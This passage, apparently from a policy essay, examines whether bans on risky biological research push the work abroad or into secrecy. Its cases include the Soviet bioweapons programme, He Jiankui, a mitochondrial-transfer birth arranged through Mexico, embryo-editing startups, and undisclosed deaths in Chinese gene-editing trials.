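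Whether the pause moved research to Wuhan does not depend on where the pandemic virus came from. Even if the virus came from the laboratory, the research that released it could have been in Wuhan for reasons unrelated to American restrictions, and the pause could have moved some other experiments there even if the virus came from an animal. Judging displacement requires knowing when the work began, who paid for it and whether any work in the United States stopped, and the grant records show most of this. NIH has said that the viruses in the experiments it funded were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have produced it, and even U.S. Right to Know accepts this.

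### Counting papers around the world

*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Georgetown University, used software to find about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, in which scientists added functions to pathogens or removed them. Scientists at American institutions contributed to about 53 percent of the papers and scientists at Chinese institutions to about 21 percent. Some papers had contributors from both countries and count towards both figures. American scientists worked with Chinese colleagues more often than with those of any other country.

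By these numbers, the United States published far more of this research in English than China did, but they are weak evidence about the most dangerous work. The survey covered all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic, and nearly twice as many papers described weakening a pathogen as strengthening one. About a quarter concerned vaccines. Of the 488 papers the team checked by hand, 58 percent involved germs that laboratories normally handle at biosafety level 2. The survey also missed secret work, unpublished company research, and papers in Chinese.

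Such a count would barely change even if all the riskiest work moved abroad. Suppose that 50 of the 7,000 papers described experiments that might create a pandemic virus, that American teams wrote all 50, and that a ban then moved all of them to China. The displacement rate would be 100 percent, but the American share of the total would fall only from 53 percent to about 52.3 percent, a change too small to distinguish from the software's errors.

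## Whether bans drive work into secrecy or offshore

Secret research does not appear in counts of published papers. Historians can study it only after somebody exposes it, so the known cases may not be typical. Those cases still show who hid the work, what it required, and whether a ban came before the secrecy. The largest known case is a weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran for about two decades in breach of a treaty. The others are much smaller and involve fertility treatment.

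### The Soviet weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. No other treaty banned an entire class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years later, according to a presentation on the Soviet programme from the University of Maryland (2019). But the Biological Weapons Convention gave no member the right to inspect another's laboratories. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

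The Soviet Union signed the treaty just as it was starting a new weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to start the programme to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders hoped that genetic engineering would produce germs better suited to war than natural ones. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover. Some of these institutes and factories belonged to the Academy of Sciences or to the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington.

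Outsiders missed most of this. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not check this claim. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to the West and revealed that the programme was ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had ordered the offensive work to stop, publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty. Senior Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

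### Whether the ban caused the secrecy

The Soviet Union was hiding its biological weapons work more than 30 years before a treaty banned such weapons. This weakens an argument that opponents of bans could make, that the work grew in a secret Soviet programme because the United States stopped. A Soviet military council ordered the first programme in a secret decree in about 1928, when no treaty prohibited countries from owning biological weapons. In 1938 the defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that his country was "fully prepared" to use them if its enemies did. Civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist countries had these weapons.

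The early programme was also dangerous. In 1937 the deputy director of the main military institute infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. Health officials prevented a wider outbreak, and the government moved the institute to an island.

If Zilinskas has dated the Soviet decision correctly, the treaty did not cause the expansion. Nixon's announcement could have, since the decision came at about the same time or soon afterwards. But Zilinskas finds other motives. Soviet generals believed that the United States was ahead in the overall military balance, their troops were fighting Chinese soldiers along the border, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind Western biology.

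Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist, saw military funding as the way to catch up. As a scientific adviser to the Soviet leadership, he could argue that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new weapons. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though he may never have said it. Most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the decision. Several thought he had little interest in weapons and mainly wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured.

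None of these motives depended on the United States having stopped. Ovchinnikov argued on the assumption that the Americans would break their word, and his argument would have been more persuasive if they had openly kept their own programme. The displacement rate in this case was probably close to zero and may have been negative. Nobody can be sure, because the Soviet documents remain classified and the former Biopreparat employees who have spoken about the programme lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions.

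The treaty may still have affected how the Soviet Union hid the work. Once the weapons were illegal, exposure would have been more embarrassing, which gave officials another reason to use civilian institutes as cover. If so, the ban made the programme harder to detect without making it larger. This drawback was perhaps small, since Western intelligence had also known very little about the programme before the Second World War, when it was legal.

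The evidence better supports the view that a treaty without inspections failed to stop a government that wanted the weapons. Inspections might have failed too, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory and there were more than 50 sites to check. But inspectors would have forced officials to keep a false story consistent at every site.

The programme also shows how rivals learn from open research. Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up an early Soviet molecular biology laboratory, recalled that his attention was caught by a 1969 American paper in *Nature* and by news that Congress had granted geneticists $10 million. Both concerned ordinary biology, so an American ban on weapons research would not have kept them from him.

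After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, and many went to better-equipped laboratories in the West. *Issues in Science and Technology* called what remained of the programme a serious proliferation threat. A government that closes a secret laboratory therefore also has to find other work for its scientists.

### Current suspicions

The April 2025 edition of the State Department's report on whether other countries keep their arms control promises has entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the biological weapons treaty, which all four have joined (State Department, 2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the report said that China's military continued research in 2024 on organisms and toxins with possible military uses, partly with the help of artificial intelligence. It also raised concerns about research in Russia, North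 Korea and Iran.

These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and such judgements have both understated and overstated threats. While American intelligence was underestimating the Soviet biological programme, Soviet deception led senior American officials to exaggerate the threat from Soviet chemical weapons. Zilinskas thinks Putin's government might start another biological programme, partly because Russia's military biology institutes are still closed to outsiders. Their secrecy justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that such a programme exists.

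If the State Department is right that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, both are breaking a ban that applies to them. That would be a failure of enforcement, and it would not show that restrictions on American universities sent any work to either country.

### He Jiankui's secret

He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. A court later revealed a third gene-edited child besides the twins he announced in 2018. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two collaborators helped him forge ethics documents, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics.

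In 2003 China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but the rule carried no criminal penalty. The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, a more general offence. China only later made implanting an edited embryo a crime, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reported. He Jiankui was therefore hiding his work from a weak rule in his own country. He had studied in the United States, but a Western ban did not drive him out, since he returned to China in 2012, three years before anyone reported editing a human embryo.

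Some Americans knew about the project. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later said that he had done no human research on the project. Stanford University reviewed what three of its scientists had known. It concluded in 2019 that they had not taken part and had expressed serious concerns to He.

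He Jiankui designed and led the project himself. Nobody has shown that an American scientist took it to him, or that he would have done less if the United States had allowed trials of edited embryos. This weakens the argument, which an opponent of bans might make, that his American contacts show displacement through a foreign partner, with American scientists taking part abroad in work they could not do at home.

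### A birth arranged through Mexico

A birth in April 2016 is a much clearer case of displacement. The mother, a 36-year-old Jordanian woman, had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. She carried a mutation that causes it in the DNA of her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A team led by John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, moved the nuclear DNA from one of her eggs into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The team fertilised the egg in New York, then sent the embryo to Mexico for transfer to the mother's womb. Zhang told *New Scientist* that in Mexico "there are no rules".

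The transfer must have taken place in the summer of 2015, several months before Congress first passed the budget rider on modified embryos, so the rider cannot have caused the move. But since 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required doctors to get its permission before using techniques like this one. Zhang did not have permission, and the requirement was enough to send the last step abroad.

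This weakens the argument that people will wait for permission, so strict regulation displaces less work than a ban. A scientist can often wait three years, but a 36-year-old woman who wants a child may not be able to. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, but its regulator did not let clinics use it until December 2016, eight months after the birth.

Mexico also had more rules than Zhang's remark suggested. César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, who study bioethics and law, argued in 2017 that the procedure had broken Mexican federal regulations on fertility research. The team had found a place where nobody stopped the work, even if it was illegal. Later that year the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

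The move probably did not make the procedure much riskier, because the same team did the difficult part in New York. But the parents declined further testing of their son unless he needed it medically, so doctors may never learn much about the long-term effects. A regulator could have made follow-up a condition of approval, though it could not have forced the parents to keep cooperating.

If Zhang would otherwise have done the transfer in New York, the displacement rate for this case was 100 percent. That one case can't be used to estimate the rate for fertility medicine as a whole, because nobody knows how many other American doctors wanted to use the technique but gave up when they could not get permission.

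### Companies that want to edit embryos

Under the moratorium on heritable genome editing proposed in 2019, governments would have allowed no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but no worldwide moratorium followed. In 2025 three organisations that represent companies and scientists in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, so a scandal over edited babies could damage their business too.

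The American budget rider already blocks clinical use in the country. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies how societies govern science, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while people discussed what should come next. But Congress has to renew it every year, which gives companies a reason to stay and lobby. Manhattan Genomics, a New York startup, said it wanted the rider revised.

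By 2025 at least three American startups hoped to edit embryos for pregnancies. None is known to have started one, at home or abroad:

| Company | Reported link abroad | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Considered adult gene-editing trials in Honduras | Stopped operating in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | A related company in the Cayman Islands | Closed by March 2026 |
| Preventive | Considered working in the United Arab Emirates | Says it is still doing preclinical research |
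| Origin Genomics | None; says it will operate only in the United States | Launched in March 2026 |

Bootstrap ran out of money. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Manhattan Genomics broke up over a dispute between its founders, one of whom objected to the separate Cayman company. The other founder, Cathy Tie, said her partner had known about it from the start. Tie then founded Origin. Cross (2026), in *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*, describes her as a college dropout who had already started a genetic screening company and a telemedicine company. People can evidently start an embryo editing company without a career in embryology, although the work itself requires one.

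The startup Preventive has attracted the most suspicion. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) called its effort "secretive" and said it was working towards the birth of an edited child. Katherine Long, one of the reporters, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* (2025) that executives had spoken privately of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate. Long said embryo editing was legal in the Emirates, but her team could not find out how the company would operate there. Startups of all kinds keep their plans quiet, so secrecy alone does not show that the company was hiding from the law.

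Harrington has estimated that editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per round of fertility treatment. At the higher price, the $30 million that Preventive has raised would pay for 6,000 rounds. Finding out whether the procedure is safe is the expensive part. American law stops a private company only from starting the pregnancy, so a company unwilling to wait would need to move only that last and cheapest step abroad, as Zhang did in 2015.

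At a meeting in California in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad and said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. The three organisations that want a ten-year ban estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. Berry was talking only about how soon someone could try it, so both estimates could be right.

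Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that owns important patents on gene editing, forbids its written licensees from using the tools to make heritable changes. A company that wants to raise money and sell its product openly has to take such terms seriously wherever it works, though a clinic willing to break the law may not.

### Research that stayed in the open

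The Columbia University study of June 2026 suggests that barring federal funding for embryo research need not drive the work into secrecy. Dieter Egli's team edited embryos at the single-cell stage without federal money and published the results. The team reported that the edits caused few of the large errors common with older methods but left most embryos with a mixture of differently edited cells. Egli told Scientific American that donors had consented and that two kinds of ethics committee had reviewed the work. Megan Allyse, a bioethicist, said universities generally seek such reviews for embryo research even though no law requires them when it is privately funded.

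Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing at American universities. That agreement can't have been very firm, because Mitalipov's team in Oregon had edited embryos nine years earlier. Komor feared that the study would lead towards enhancement. Egli disagreed, saying the method had shown toxic effects that nobody could justify without a medical need.

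Some expertise is moving from universities into companies. Aleksei Mikhalchenko left Oregon Health and Science University in June 2025 to help start a biotechnology company called e184 Repro. He found it striking that several startups had appeared at once and told Undark, "Maybe some people know more than scientists know in academic labs," but he offered no evidence of this. Companies have less reason than universities to publish, so outsiders may learn less about the research even if it stays in the country.

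### Japan's new law

Until 2026 Japan relied on a rule much like the one He Jiankui broke. Government guidelines prohibited researchers from putting an edited embryo into a womb, but they carried no penalties (Science Japan, 2025). On 17 July 2026 parliament passed a law that bans implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both, according to *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

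The law also covers embryos made with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Without that provision, somebody could have avoided the ban by using such embryos. Basic research remains legal. Under the government's plan, described in Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025), scientists have to submit their projects for review, and the government can order them to change or stop the work. Only serious violations, such as implantation, lead to criminal punishment.

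It is too early to know whether Japan's law on genome-edited embryos will send anyone abroad. In late October the science ministry was still preparing for the law to take effect. It proposed revising five sets of research guidelines and abolishing a sixth, with comments due by 30 November (日本時事新聞, *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止 11月30日まで意見募集*, 2026). But the law gives Japanese scientists little reason to leave, because they can still legally study edited embryos in the laboratory at home. It is more likely to affect parents who want a child from an edited embryo.

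As more countries with good clinics pass such laws, fewer people may travel for the treatment, but those who do will have to choose among less careful clinics. As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of the attempts stopped at home move to clinics that are twice as risky. Those attempts bring back 40 percent of the original risk (0.2 × 2). If new bans elsewhere cut the share that moves to 10 percent, but the remaining clinics are five times as risky as those at home, 50 percent comes back (0.1 × 5). The extra bans have then made things slightly worse, although the home country's ban still removes half of the risk. If the share falls to 5 percent, only 25 percent comes back, and the extra bans have helped. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on the last few countries without a rule.

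### What makes work easy to hide or move

The number of people who know about a project has a large effect on how long it can stay secret. Let p be the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If n people know and each acts independently, the chance that the secret survives for t years is:

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing a secret, ten people have an 82 percent chance of keeping it for two years. For a thousand people, the chance is about two in a billion.

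Pathogen experts at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, kept the scale of their work from the West for about 17 years. For 1,500 people to have even a 50 percent chance of doing that, each one's yearly chance of exposing the programme would have to be about 1 in 37,000. A police state can make the risk that low by restricting foreign travel, punishing anyone who talks and giving each person only part of the story, but a private company or a university cannot. The Soviet example is therefore a poor guide to what American scientists would do under a ban, though it is a better guide to what a hostile government might do with or without one.

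Scientists who want recognition for a discovery also have to reveal it eventually. He Jiankui planned to announce his work, but a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found its entry in a public Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story just before he did. Zhang's team presented its results to other doctors. Secrecy in such cases usually lasts months or a few years, which is still long enough for a child to be born.

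Work that can attract paying customers, such as embryo editing, is easier to move abroad but harder to hide than research on dangerous pathogens, which has no such customers. Customers can replace the funding that research loses under a ban, and many are willing to travel. But a clinic needs advertising, or at least word of mouth, to find them. A lasting trade in edited embryos would therefore probably look more like open medical tourism than a network of hidden laboratories.

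The equipment matters too. A fertility clinic already has most of what it needs to implant an edited embryo, whereas few laboratories are equipped for contested pathogen experiments:

| Kind of work | How easy it is to hide | How easy it is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Government weapons programme | Possible for years if the state can silence its staff | Rarely necessary, because the state controls its own laboratories |
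| University research on dangerous pathogens | Difficult, because of the buildings, the staff and the wish to publish | Difficult without a foreign funder and a suitable laboratory |
| Laboratory research on edited embryos | Fairly easy for a small team | Fairly easy, but there is little reason to move where private funding is legal |
| Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Easy for one birth, difficult for a business | Easiest, because patients can travel and many cities have fertility clinics |

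Small projects are the hardest to detect, so governments depend on people who know about them to report them. Several scientists in the United States heard about He Jiankui's plans before the twins were born, and at least some of them told him they objected, but none made the plans public. They may not have known whom to tell, or whether a Chinese regulator would listen to a foreigner. A scientist who heard of such a plan today would face much the same problem if the clinic were in a country with no clear rule and no regulator to call.

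## How closely China supervises sensitive research

China now has a criminal law against implanting edited embryos and a ministry responsible for stopping it. Yet in 2026 journalists revealed that two children had died the year before in Chinese gene-editing trials without the public being told. The displacement argument holds only if research moves somewhere less careful, and whether China is less careful depends on whether one looks at its rules or at how officials enforce them.

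### The rules on paper

Chinese rules on biotechnology have often followed a scandal or a foreign discovery. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, a scholarly survey, describes the 2003 principles on embryonic stem cells, which allowed research aimed at treatments but opposed using the cells for reproduction. Misuse of cell therapies led to rules in 2009 that sorted medical techniques into three categories.

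The response to He Jiankui's experiment was tougher. An amendment to the criminal law took effect in March 2021, making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison. A biosecurity law followed in April 2021, which sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval or registration for the first two. In July 2024 the science ministry published an ethical guideline on human genome editing that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing for the time being.

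On embryos, the three countries compare as follows:

| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | A crime, with up to seven years in prison | Blocked by the annual budget rider | A crime, with up to ten years in prison |
| Editing embryos in the laboratory | Allowed for up to 14 days, under government guidelines | Allowed with private money, with no legal time limit | Allowed for up to 14 days, with a licence |

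China is stricter than the United States on both points. It has also been stricter than Britain on mixing human and animal material. In 2003 the Shanghai scientist Hui Zhen Sheng caused an international controversy by creating human-rabbit embryos. She had approval for the work, but the Chinese authorities quickly banned it. Britain later decided to allow research on hybrid embryos, after a parliamentary inquiry that drew on Sheng's views.

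Some Chinese ethicists thought the ban was a mistake because it punished a scientist who had followed the rules. When Huang Junjiu's embryo experiment caused a similar outcry in 2015, they persuaded the government to defend him on the grounds that he had broken no rules.

These laws say little about editing the cells of an existing patient, which is where the deaths occurred.

### Trials started by hospital researchers

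A company that wants to sell a new drug in China normally asks the national drug regulator for permission to test it in people. Doctors at major hospitals have been able to start small trials of new cell or gene therapies without going to the regulator, once the hospital's own reviewers had agreed. These studies are called investigator-initiated trials.

McCarthy notes in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that other countries have similar arrangements, which can help patients whose diseases are too rare to interest a company. China uses them on a large scale. An analysis that McCarthy cites found more than 1,000 trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, with over 30,000 participants, twice as many as in the trials that the national regulator oversaw.

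The main attraction of these trials is speed. Researchers can begin them faster and with fewer requirements than the standard process allows in either China or the United States, according to OODA Loop's *After 2 undisclosed gene therapy deaths*. A company can find out from a handful of patients whether a treatment seems to work, then use the results to raise money or plan a larger trial. Large foreign drugmakers and investors have taken a strong interest in the data, and some have since signed deals, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). The foreign partner gets early evidence from patients without running the first trial itself. Cross (2026) reports in *Three deaths in China shake trust* that many leaders of American biotechnology companies envy the system.

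Patients can benefit too. In August 2025 a Shanghai company announced that it had successfully treated its first sickle cell patient, a 21-year-old Nigerian woman, in a trial with a hospital in Guangxi (China Daily's *Sickle cell case cured by Shanghai tech* (2025)). A company's report on one patient is too little evidence to judge how well the therapy works, but few people with sickle cell disease would want such trials to stop.

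Chinese hospitals would attract trials because of their speed and cost even if no Western country prohibited any research. Gene editing in existing patients is already legal in the United States. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave an infant, KJ Muldoon, a custom treatment for a life-threatening metabolic disorder, and it saved him. Counting the Chinese trials as the result of a ban therefore overestimates the displacement rate. If American companies go to China to avoid the ordinary requirements for a drug trial, as the House Select Committee suspects, then regulation is displacing the work, and allowing more kinds of research in the United States would not bring it back.

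### The death in Shanghai

In July 2023, the family of a girl whom *Science* called Mei approached Qiu Zilong, a well-known neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school. Mei had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare condition that delays development, because one letter of her DNA was wrong. Her case was fairly mild, but she was falling behind at kindergarten. Qiu's team designed a treatment that used viruses to carry a gene editor into her brain. It would have been the first gene-editing therapy directed at a patient's brain.

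Mei received the injection at Xinhua Hospital on 24 March 2025 and died a week later, aged six. The public learned of it in July 2026, when *Science* and Retraction Watch, which investigates scientific misconduct, published a joint investigation. Borrell (2026) reported in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that the parents had put $860,000 of their own and their relatives' money into the project. The Shanghai government's task force (2026) published its findings on 13 November and confirmed most of the account.

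The most serious failure came before the treatment. The hospital's ethics committee knew that the safety evidence was inadequate and asked for more, then approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving it. The monkey safety report was finished in February. According to CRISPR Medicine News' *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*, all four monkeys had moderate to severe liver damage, and one given a high dose also had a kidney injury. The task force found that Qiu's team did not pass the results to the doctor in charge of the trial in time, so nobody acted on them.

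James Wilson, who led the American trial in which the teenager Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999, said the monkey results should have led to more studies at lower doses (Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris*). Gelsinger had received a high dose of a virus carrying a corrective gene.

Accounts of the consent form differ slightly. Jane Qiu (2026), in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, writes that it did not warn of possible death. The task force said the form disclosed serious complications but did not emphasize the risk of death enough. The parents say nobody warned them that their daughter could die.

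Money had also compromised the researchers. The task force found that the family had paid 5.34 million yuan towards the research, mostly to two companies that made the viruses and tested them on animals. The family also gave members of the team 1.06 million yuan in cash and gifts, including 900,000 yuan in cash to the first author of the team's paper. The paper, published in *Nature* in February 2026, described the animal experiments but did not mention the family's money or Mei's death. *Nature* says the researchers never told it about a human trial.

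Officials had known about the case for a long time. The hospital's ethics committee met two days after Mei died and blamed the treatment. In September 2025 the district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, according to McCarthy, partly for failing to supervise the trial properly. The doctor in charge received "verbal counseling". After the *Science* article, the authorities dismissed Qiu and the paper's first author, barred both from government research projects for five years, and demoted or disciplined several hospital officials.

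The publicity had become much worse between the two sets of penalties, but the evidence had not. Chinese officials can evidently investigate a prestigious hospital and punish its staff when they want to, but the case suggests they may not do so until somebody makes the failure public. *Science* could do that only because the parents were willing to talk.

### Other undisclosed deaths

On 5 August 2026, two weeks after the *Science* article, the Shanghai company HuidaGene disclosed that a child had died a year earlier in its trial of a gene-editing treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reported that the disclosure followed a months-long investigation by the medical news site STAT.

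The child was the fourth and last patient in the trial and had received a high dose. HuidaGene's former chief executive acknowledged that such a dose could cause severe side effects. National Business Daily reported that he left after failing to persuade the company to publish a full account. HuidaGene says it told the hospital's reviewers on time and submitted its analysis to a journal in January 2026. The company was slow to inform the public, but the findings, including the death, appeared in *Cell* in October.

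A third death, in a trial of a treatment from RiboX Therapeutics, came to light soon afterwards. Several researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients, and the founder of a patients' organisation said she knew of other unreported deaths. These claims are anonymous or general, so nobody can calculate a death rate from them. Dividing three deaths by 30,000 participants would not give a meaningful rate either, because the true number of deaths from these treatments is unknown.

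Part of the danger comes from the technology rather than from Chinese supervision. High doses of the type of virus HuidaGene used have also killed patients in other countries, including boys with Duchenne. But a similar death in the United States was disclosed much sooner. Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old with the same disease, died in October 2022 as the only volunteer in an American gene-editing trial. The nonprofit behind the trial made his death public by early November (Ungar (2022), *A 27-year-old with a rare disease has died*). Other researchers therefore learned of the danger within weeks, while Chinese teams planning similar trials after Mei's death had to wait 16 months. The nonprofit may have been unusually open because Horgan's brother had founded it.

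Some foreigners knew earlier. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Cross that he had heard about both trials early on and thought they had "all the makings of a disaster".

### What the 2026 regulation changes

China had been planning tighter rules since 2019. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, trace the two-track system through a draft regulation that the government published for comment that year. The final version did not appear until the autumn of 2025, after both children had died, and it came into force on 1 May 2026. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) limits these trials to hospitals in China's top grade. It addresses most of what went wrong in Shanghai, though not all of it:

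| What went wrong | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| The ethics committee approved the trial before seeing the safety report | Laboratory and animal research must first show that the technique is safe and effective |
| National officials had no part in approving the trial | The hospital must register the trial with the national health ministry within five working days of approving it |
| The family paid for the research | Nobody may charge participants for the research |
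| The death stayed secret | The hospital must pause the trial after a severe reaction and report to the ministry within five working days of the reviewers' decision on whether to continue |

The hospital's committees still make the first decision. The ministry can then have experts assess a registered trial, and must stop it if they find a major risk. A committee could again approve a trial without the evidence it asked for, but the hospital now has to send the animal results to the ministry, where somebody else may notice them.

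The ban on charging participants may also be easy to avoid. Mei's family gave most of its money as donations and paid the suppliers directly, and a hospital could argue that it had charged nothing. Reports of severe reactions go to the ministry rather than the public, so another death could remain secret unless the ministry announced it.

The government wrote the regulation to help commercialize treatments as well as to make research safer. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the regulation creates a new route to commercial use with the health ministry's approval. The drug regulator's route typically takes five to eight years. Draft rules for these approvals, which the ministry published in April 2026, would close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatment (Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical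 Therapies* (2026)). A hospital that hopes to sell a treatment will have a strong reason to report good results, so the new route could increase the pressure that the safety rules are meant to control.

Calvin Ho of Monash University told McCarthy that it would be speculation to say the regulation would have saved Mei, though he hoped it would have made the hospital more careful. Shanghai has begun inspecting other trials. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) quotes Xu Anlong, a Chinese university dean, as saying the industry is moving from "wild growth" to "regulated prosperity". It is too soon to tell whether he is right, since the regulation had been in force for only seven months by the beginning of December.

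### Chinese critics and ethics dumping

Some of the harshest criticism has come from inside China. The bioethicist Renzong Qiu (2026), in *The M Case*, called Qiu Zilong "a second He Jiankui" and the ethics committee a rubber stamp. Renzong Qiu thinks the existing rules had "essentially not been implemented" at the hospital and university, and suspects that other institutions are hiding similar cases. He wants the health ministry to review every trial of this kind, and would ban medical scientists from owning health companies and prohibit first trials of any treatment that might kill or permanently disable a patient. That last rule would rule out much of gene therapy, including treatments for people who would otherwise die.

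Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, finds Mei's case more worrying than He Jiankui's. He Jiankui was a little-known scientist at a new university, whereas Qiu Zilong was an established one at a leading institution. Zhang had also warned that earlier Chinese rules did not cover research paid for by companies, philanthropists or crowdfunding (Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’*). American rules on pathogen research have a similar gap.

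Chinese ethicists dislike the idea that their country is biology's "Wild East". Within a day of He's announcement, 122 Chinese scientists condemned it. Xiaomei Zhai and three colleagues argued that he had broken both Chinese and international rules, and that East and West were not ethically divided (BioEdge's *Chinese bioethicists defend their country’s reputation* (2025)). In March 2023 Chinese scholars issued a statement condemning He again and protesting against the secrecy around his sentencing. They released it on the opening day of the national legislature's annual session, when the government is least tolerant of criticism.

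They also complain that foreigners engage in ethics dumping, which means taking research that would be unacceptable or illegal at home to a country with weaker oversight. One well-documented example involves Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte, a Spanish biologist then at the Salk Institute in California. In 2019 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that his team had created embryos in China that contained both human and monkey cells. A Spanish collaborator told the newspaper that the team had worked there to avoid legal problems. The team published its results in 2021 with scientists in Kunming.

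If the collaborator was right, this is a case of displacement to China, unlike the Wuhan grant. But the Kunming laboratory was also one of the world's leading centres for research on monkeys, so the team might have gone there anyway. Either way, people who complain about ethics dumping accept that restricted work can move and that Chinese oversight has sometimes been weaker, which partly supports opponents of bans. But Chinese ethicists also hold the visiting scientists responsible, and a foreign government can act on that without lifting its ban, as Germany does with stem cells.

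### What this means for the risk ratio

Before May 2026, experimental gene therapy was probably riskier in a Chinese hospital trial than in a trial supervised by the American drug regulator, but nobody can say by how much. Xiao Xiao, who co-founded a Chinese gene therapy company, told National Business Daily that comparable trials approved by China's national regulator had caused no deaths. If so, the danger came from hospital trials without that approval rather than from medicine in China generally. But he gave no figures, and his industry would benefit if people believed this.

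A risk ratio based on supervision can also change quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers at home let one in ten dangerous trials go ahead and reviewers abroad let five in ten go ahead. If the trials are otherwise the same, the risk ratio is 5. If a ban at home sends 40 percent of the work abroad, the change in total risk is −1 + 0.4 × 5 = +1, so the ban doubles the risk. If reform abroad cuts the number of dangerous trials that go ahead from five to two, the ratio falls to 2 and the change becomes −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the same ban reduces the risk. A country that restricts research therefore has an interest in better supervision elsewhere.

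Foreign regulators have some influence over that supervision, because Chinese companies want to sell their drugs abroad. In August 2026 two American lawmakers cited the three deaths when they urged the Food and Drug Administration to examine Chinese data more closely. If the agency accepted results only from trials that had disclosed every death, companies would lose money by hiding one. Refusing all Chinese data would remove that incentive, because the agency would reject honest trials too.

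### Why hospitals reveal little about pathogen laboratories

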